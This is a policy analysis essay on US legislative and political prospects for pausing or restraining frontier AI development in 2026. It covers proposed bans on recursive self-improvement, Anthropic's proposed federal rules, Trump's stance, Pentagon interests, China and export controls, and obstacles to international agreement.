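Over time the department could become a program champion for restraint, a role nobody in the federal government has today. Its staff would have an interest in keeping the controls and would have the expertise to defend them before Congress.

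Even some groups that want strong AI rules have not endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the bill's sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". The bill had not become law by early December. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### A ban on AI that builds better AI

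Other Democrats have focused on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported in late September that Representative Ro Khanna of California planned a broad AI bill that would temporarily ban the practice. In November, Casar called such a ban a priority for the next Congress, according to *Reason* magazine.

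The idea also came up in the contest for Senate majority leader, in which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Chuck Schumer. On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men, asking for a plan for "day one". He suggested that they "consider banning" recursive self-improvement and set up a select committee on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

Van Hollen replied with a plan for independent evaluation of leading AI companies, legal liability for the harm their products cause, and a joint congressional committee. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) does not list a ban on self-improvement among his proposals. The committee could still matter in the long run, because members who gain influence by overseeing AI would have a reason to keep the subject on the agenda, as members of the armed services committees do with weapons.

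A ban on self-improvement could slow development a great deal, even though it sounds narrower than a pause. In November the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a ban removed all of that help, Anthropic would need almost a year to make the progress it now makes in six months.

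A ban on fully autonomous self-improvement would do much less, because models cannot yet build their successors without people. Lawmakers would have to draw a line between the two. Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and an inspector could not easily tell whether a given piece of code makes a product more convenient or the next model more capable.

### The rules Anthropic's chief executive wants

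Dario Amodei's essay of November 30 proposes five principles for a federal law. It is not a bill. The waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve the next one is the best-known part, but Parekh thinks the other principles go further:

- Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, not only before they sell it.
- A government agency, or testers it licenses, would check models for dangers such as hacking and loss of control, and the government could block a release or a training run.
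- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do.
- An agency would hold back models that reach certain levels of ability until their safety and security measures match.

Parekh calls the combination "something close to a license to train". Under it, the agency could impose a pause without Congress voting for one by repeatedly refusing permission, or let development continue at nearly full speed by approving every model.

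In September, Amodei had also suggested limiting the computing power that companies use for research on new abilities. He now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do, because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh points out that a limit on computing would hurt chip sales directly, unlike a limit on abilities. Nvidia and the rest of the chip industry therefore have less reason to fight a law that limits abilities. But such a law would be harder to enforce, because abilities are harder to measure than chips.

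Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed. This conflicts with the White House's efforts to curtail state AI laws and with a 2025 attempt to block state rules without passing any federal ones.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as "chilly". Some critics want regulation but do not trust its design to a company that is winning the AI race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and asks why the AI industry should police itself. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own, which called for shared limits on AI's abilities. According to Parekh, their essay names no role for government and no means of enforcement. Members of Congress can therefore quote Anthropic more easily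 than OpenAI to show that AI developers support a law.

### What Trump has said

Trump's tone changed during the fall of 2026. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Eight days later he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. That same week he hosted Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington. Amodei credits the White House with steps toward a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other.

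The administration has since relied on voluntary measures. AI chief executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages companies to let outside evaluators in. In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

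These remarks are compatible with a law on testing or reporting incidents, which Trump could call guardrails, but he probably could not sign a pause without reversing himself. After the election he posted a picture of a red hat with "VETO" on it, and House Republicans had voted to sustain his vetoes as recently as January. Lotz adds that vetoing popular bills could help the Democrats in the 2028 election. The veto threat may therefore weaken if voters come to care about AI as much as they do about prices.

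### A coalition that does not yet agree

Republican leaders kept AI restrictions from passing while they controlled Congress. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats expect to introduce many bills on AI systems and data centers in January. By mid-September, members of Congress had already introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026).

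Democrats want different things from AI legislation, such as lower electricity bills, protection for workers, or limits on superintelligence, so they may each prefer a separate bill. The Osprey's backers in the House also had different motives, but they all wanted money for the same aircraft. AI legislation also has to compete for time with health care and ending the war with Iran, which House Democratic leaders say are their first priorities, according to ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026).

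In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. This bipartisan concern could help a bill win the Republican votes it needs. But people could answer the question without accepting any downsides of a slowdown, and someone can think AI is developing too fast without wanting Congress to stop it.

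Candidates for governor who campaigned for tougher data center rules won in several states, including Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to Parekh. These wins are better evidence of voters' concern about local construction than of concern about dangerous models.

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily to influence such races. Leading the Future, a group of political committees, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers who included Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Barnett cites it as an example of how the industry is likely to resist restraint. Brockman has helped fund this campaign against strict AI laws and also co-written an essay calling for limits on AI, which is consistent if he wants companies to choose the limits. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor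 AI safeguards.

The money did not prevent the election of a Congress more interested in regulation. Its effect on the results is otherwise hard to judge, because Leading the Future supports candidates of both parties and many other issues affected the vote. Campaign money may matter more in 2027 than it did on election day, because 41 senators who fear the industry's spending would be enough to block a pause bill with a filibuster.

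### Would any agency defend AI as the Marines defended the Osprey?

The Pentagon is the most likely program champion. In July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In early 2026 it fell out with Anthropic because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by labeling Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain.

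In that dispute the Pentagon was defending its freedom to use existing models as it chose, not the training of new ones. It was also willing to lose one supplier while others remained, whereas the Marines would accept only the Osprey.

Intelligence agencies also have growing influence over AI policy. On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Officials who read about Chinese capabilities every day may be especially wary of a pause, but they also read about AI-assisted hacking. Fears about foreign spies led to the Commerce Department's order in June, so national security officials can restrict American models as well as promote them.

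No president has asked these agencies to accept a pause, so they have not had to defend AI against their own superiors. Marine commandants opposed Dick Cheney over the Osprey only after he tried to cancel it. If a later president ordered a pause, agencies would probably fight hardest to keep the models they already use. A pause that let them keep those models would remove much of that objection, but they would still fear that a rival military would soon have better ones.

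Defense officials might also resist inspections. Barnett notes that countries may have large numbers of AI chips in sensitive military data centers and may be unwilling to show them to foreigners. The Pentagon could then say it supports limits in principle while opposing the inspections that would make them credible.

### The argument about China

The simplest objection to an American pause is that China would overtake the United States. As with a company that pauses alone, that depends on whether the pause lasts longer than the lead.

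Trump says the United States is ahead of China "by a lot", while Amodei says the lead is usually 6 to 12 months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated in early December that the best downloadable Chinese model was only about three months behind the best public American ones. His comparison leaves out unreleased models, so it may not show how far apart the laboratories are. A 90-day halt might use up the whole lead by his measure, but less than half of it by Amodei's.

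A pause in the United States could change the speed of AI development in China. Chinese companies can learn from American models and published research, so a halt would give them less to copy. But Chinese leaders might spend more if they saw the pause as a chance to win.

Export controls are one reply to concerns about China, because they slow its AI development without its consent. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. Amodei wants to keep chips away from China while seeking an agreement with it. Mowshowitz supports three export-control bills, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Van Hollen also wants stronger controls. Lawmakers could pair export controls with limits at home to reassure Republicans that China would not benefit.

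Nvidia would probably oppose that deal. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disagreed with Amodei about China all year, and a law that combined both measures could reduce Nvidia's sales in two places. Smugglers also get chips past export controls, and the controls do not restrict chips that China makes itself.

Export controls would probably not be enough for a pause of more than a few months, because each side would need to know that the other had stopped. Barnett thinks an agreement is still conceivable because the United States and China dominate AI development and could each bring in their allies. He points to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Satellite images, electricity use and records of chip sales could provide some of the verification, so inspectors would not have to enter every sensitive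 building.

American politicians disagree about whether to wait for such an agreement. Casar told Roll Call that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without one. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wants Trump and Xi to agree on "basic inspections and safety standards". That would be a modest start, and the hotline is a smaller step still, but officials who have never exchanged information about an AI accident are unlikely to let each other inspect a data center.

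Fear of China would make a long pause by the United States alone very hard to pass. It is a much weaker objection to a halt of a few weeks, or to Amodei's waiting period, which would let companies keep working. A politician who believes Trump's account of the American lead should find those measures especially easy to accept.

### Which obstacles grow with time

Barnett examines five political obstacles to restraint and judges how easily governments could undo each one. He considers three reversible: the influence of AI companies, countries' refusal to accept inspections, and leaders' unwillingness to punish cheating. He thinks the other two would be difficult to reverse: society's dependence on AI, and either the spread of AI development to more countries or a war between the United States and China.

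The events of 2026 mostly support Barnett's view of company influence. Governors who had courted data centers turned against them within a year, and the industry's spending did not save the Congress that had protected it. Barnett expected company leaders to lobby against restraint, and many do, but he did not allow for a chief executive asking Congress for the power to block training runs. That makes the obstacle look easier to reverse than he suggests.

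The same companies are also getting richer and gaining more shareholders, customers and allied unions. Barnett thinks company influence and public dependence make each other worse. If so, influence may be easy to reverse now but difficult in five years, and a single rating would not show that change.

Barnett's rating of dependence varies with what governments try to stop. People who rely on AI at work would object strongly to losing it, and their number will grow every year. They would lose much less if only the next model were delayed. Barnett recommends letting people keep using existing systems, partly for this reason. But the economy also depends on AI investment, which a training pause could reduce.

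The rating for the refusal of inspections is the most open to doubt. A new president could reverse the policy in a day, but could not recover the time lost while it was in force. Barnett considers improvements in training methods almost impossible to reverse. If the United States and China refused inspections until early 2029, developers might by then be able to train a model as capable as today's best on far fewer chips. Inspectors would have to find much smaller data centers, and each country would have more reason to suspect that the other was hiding one.
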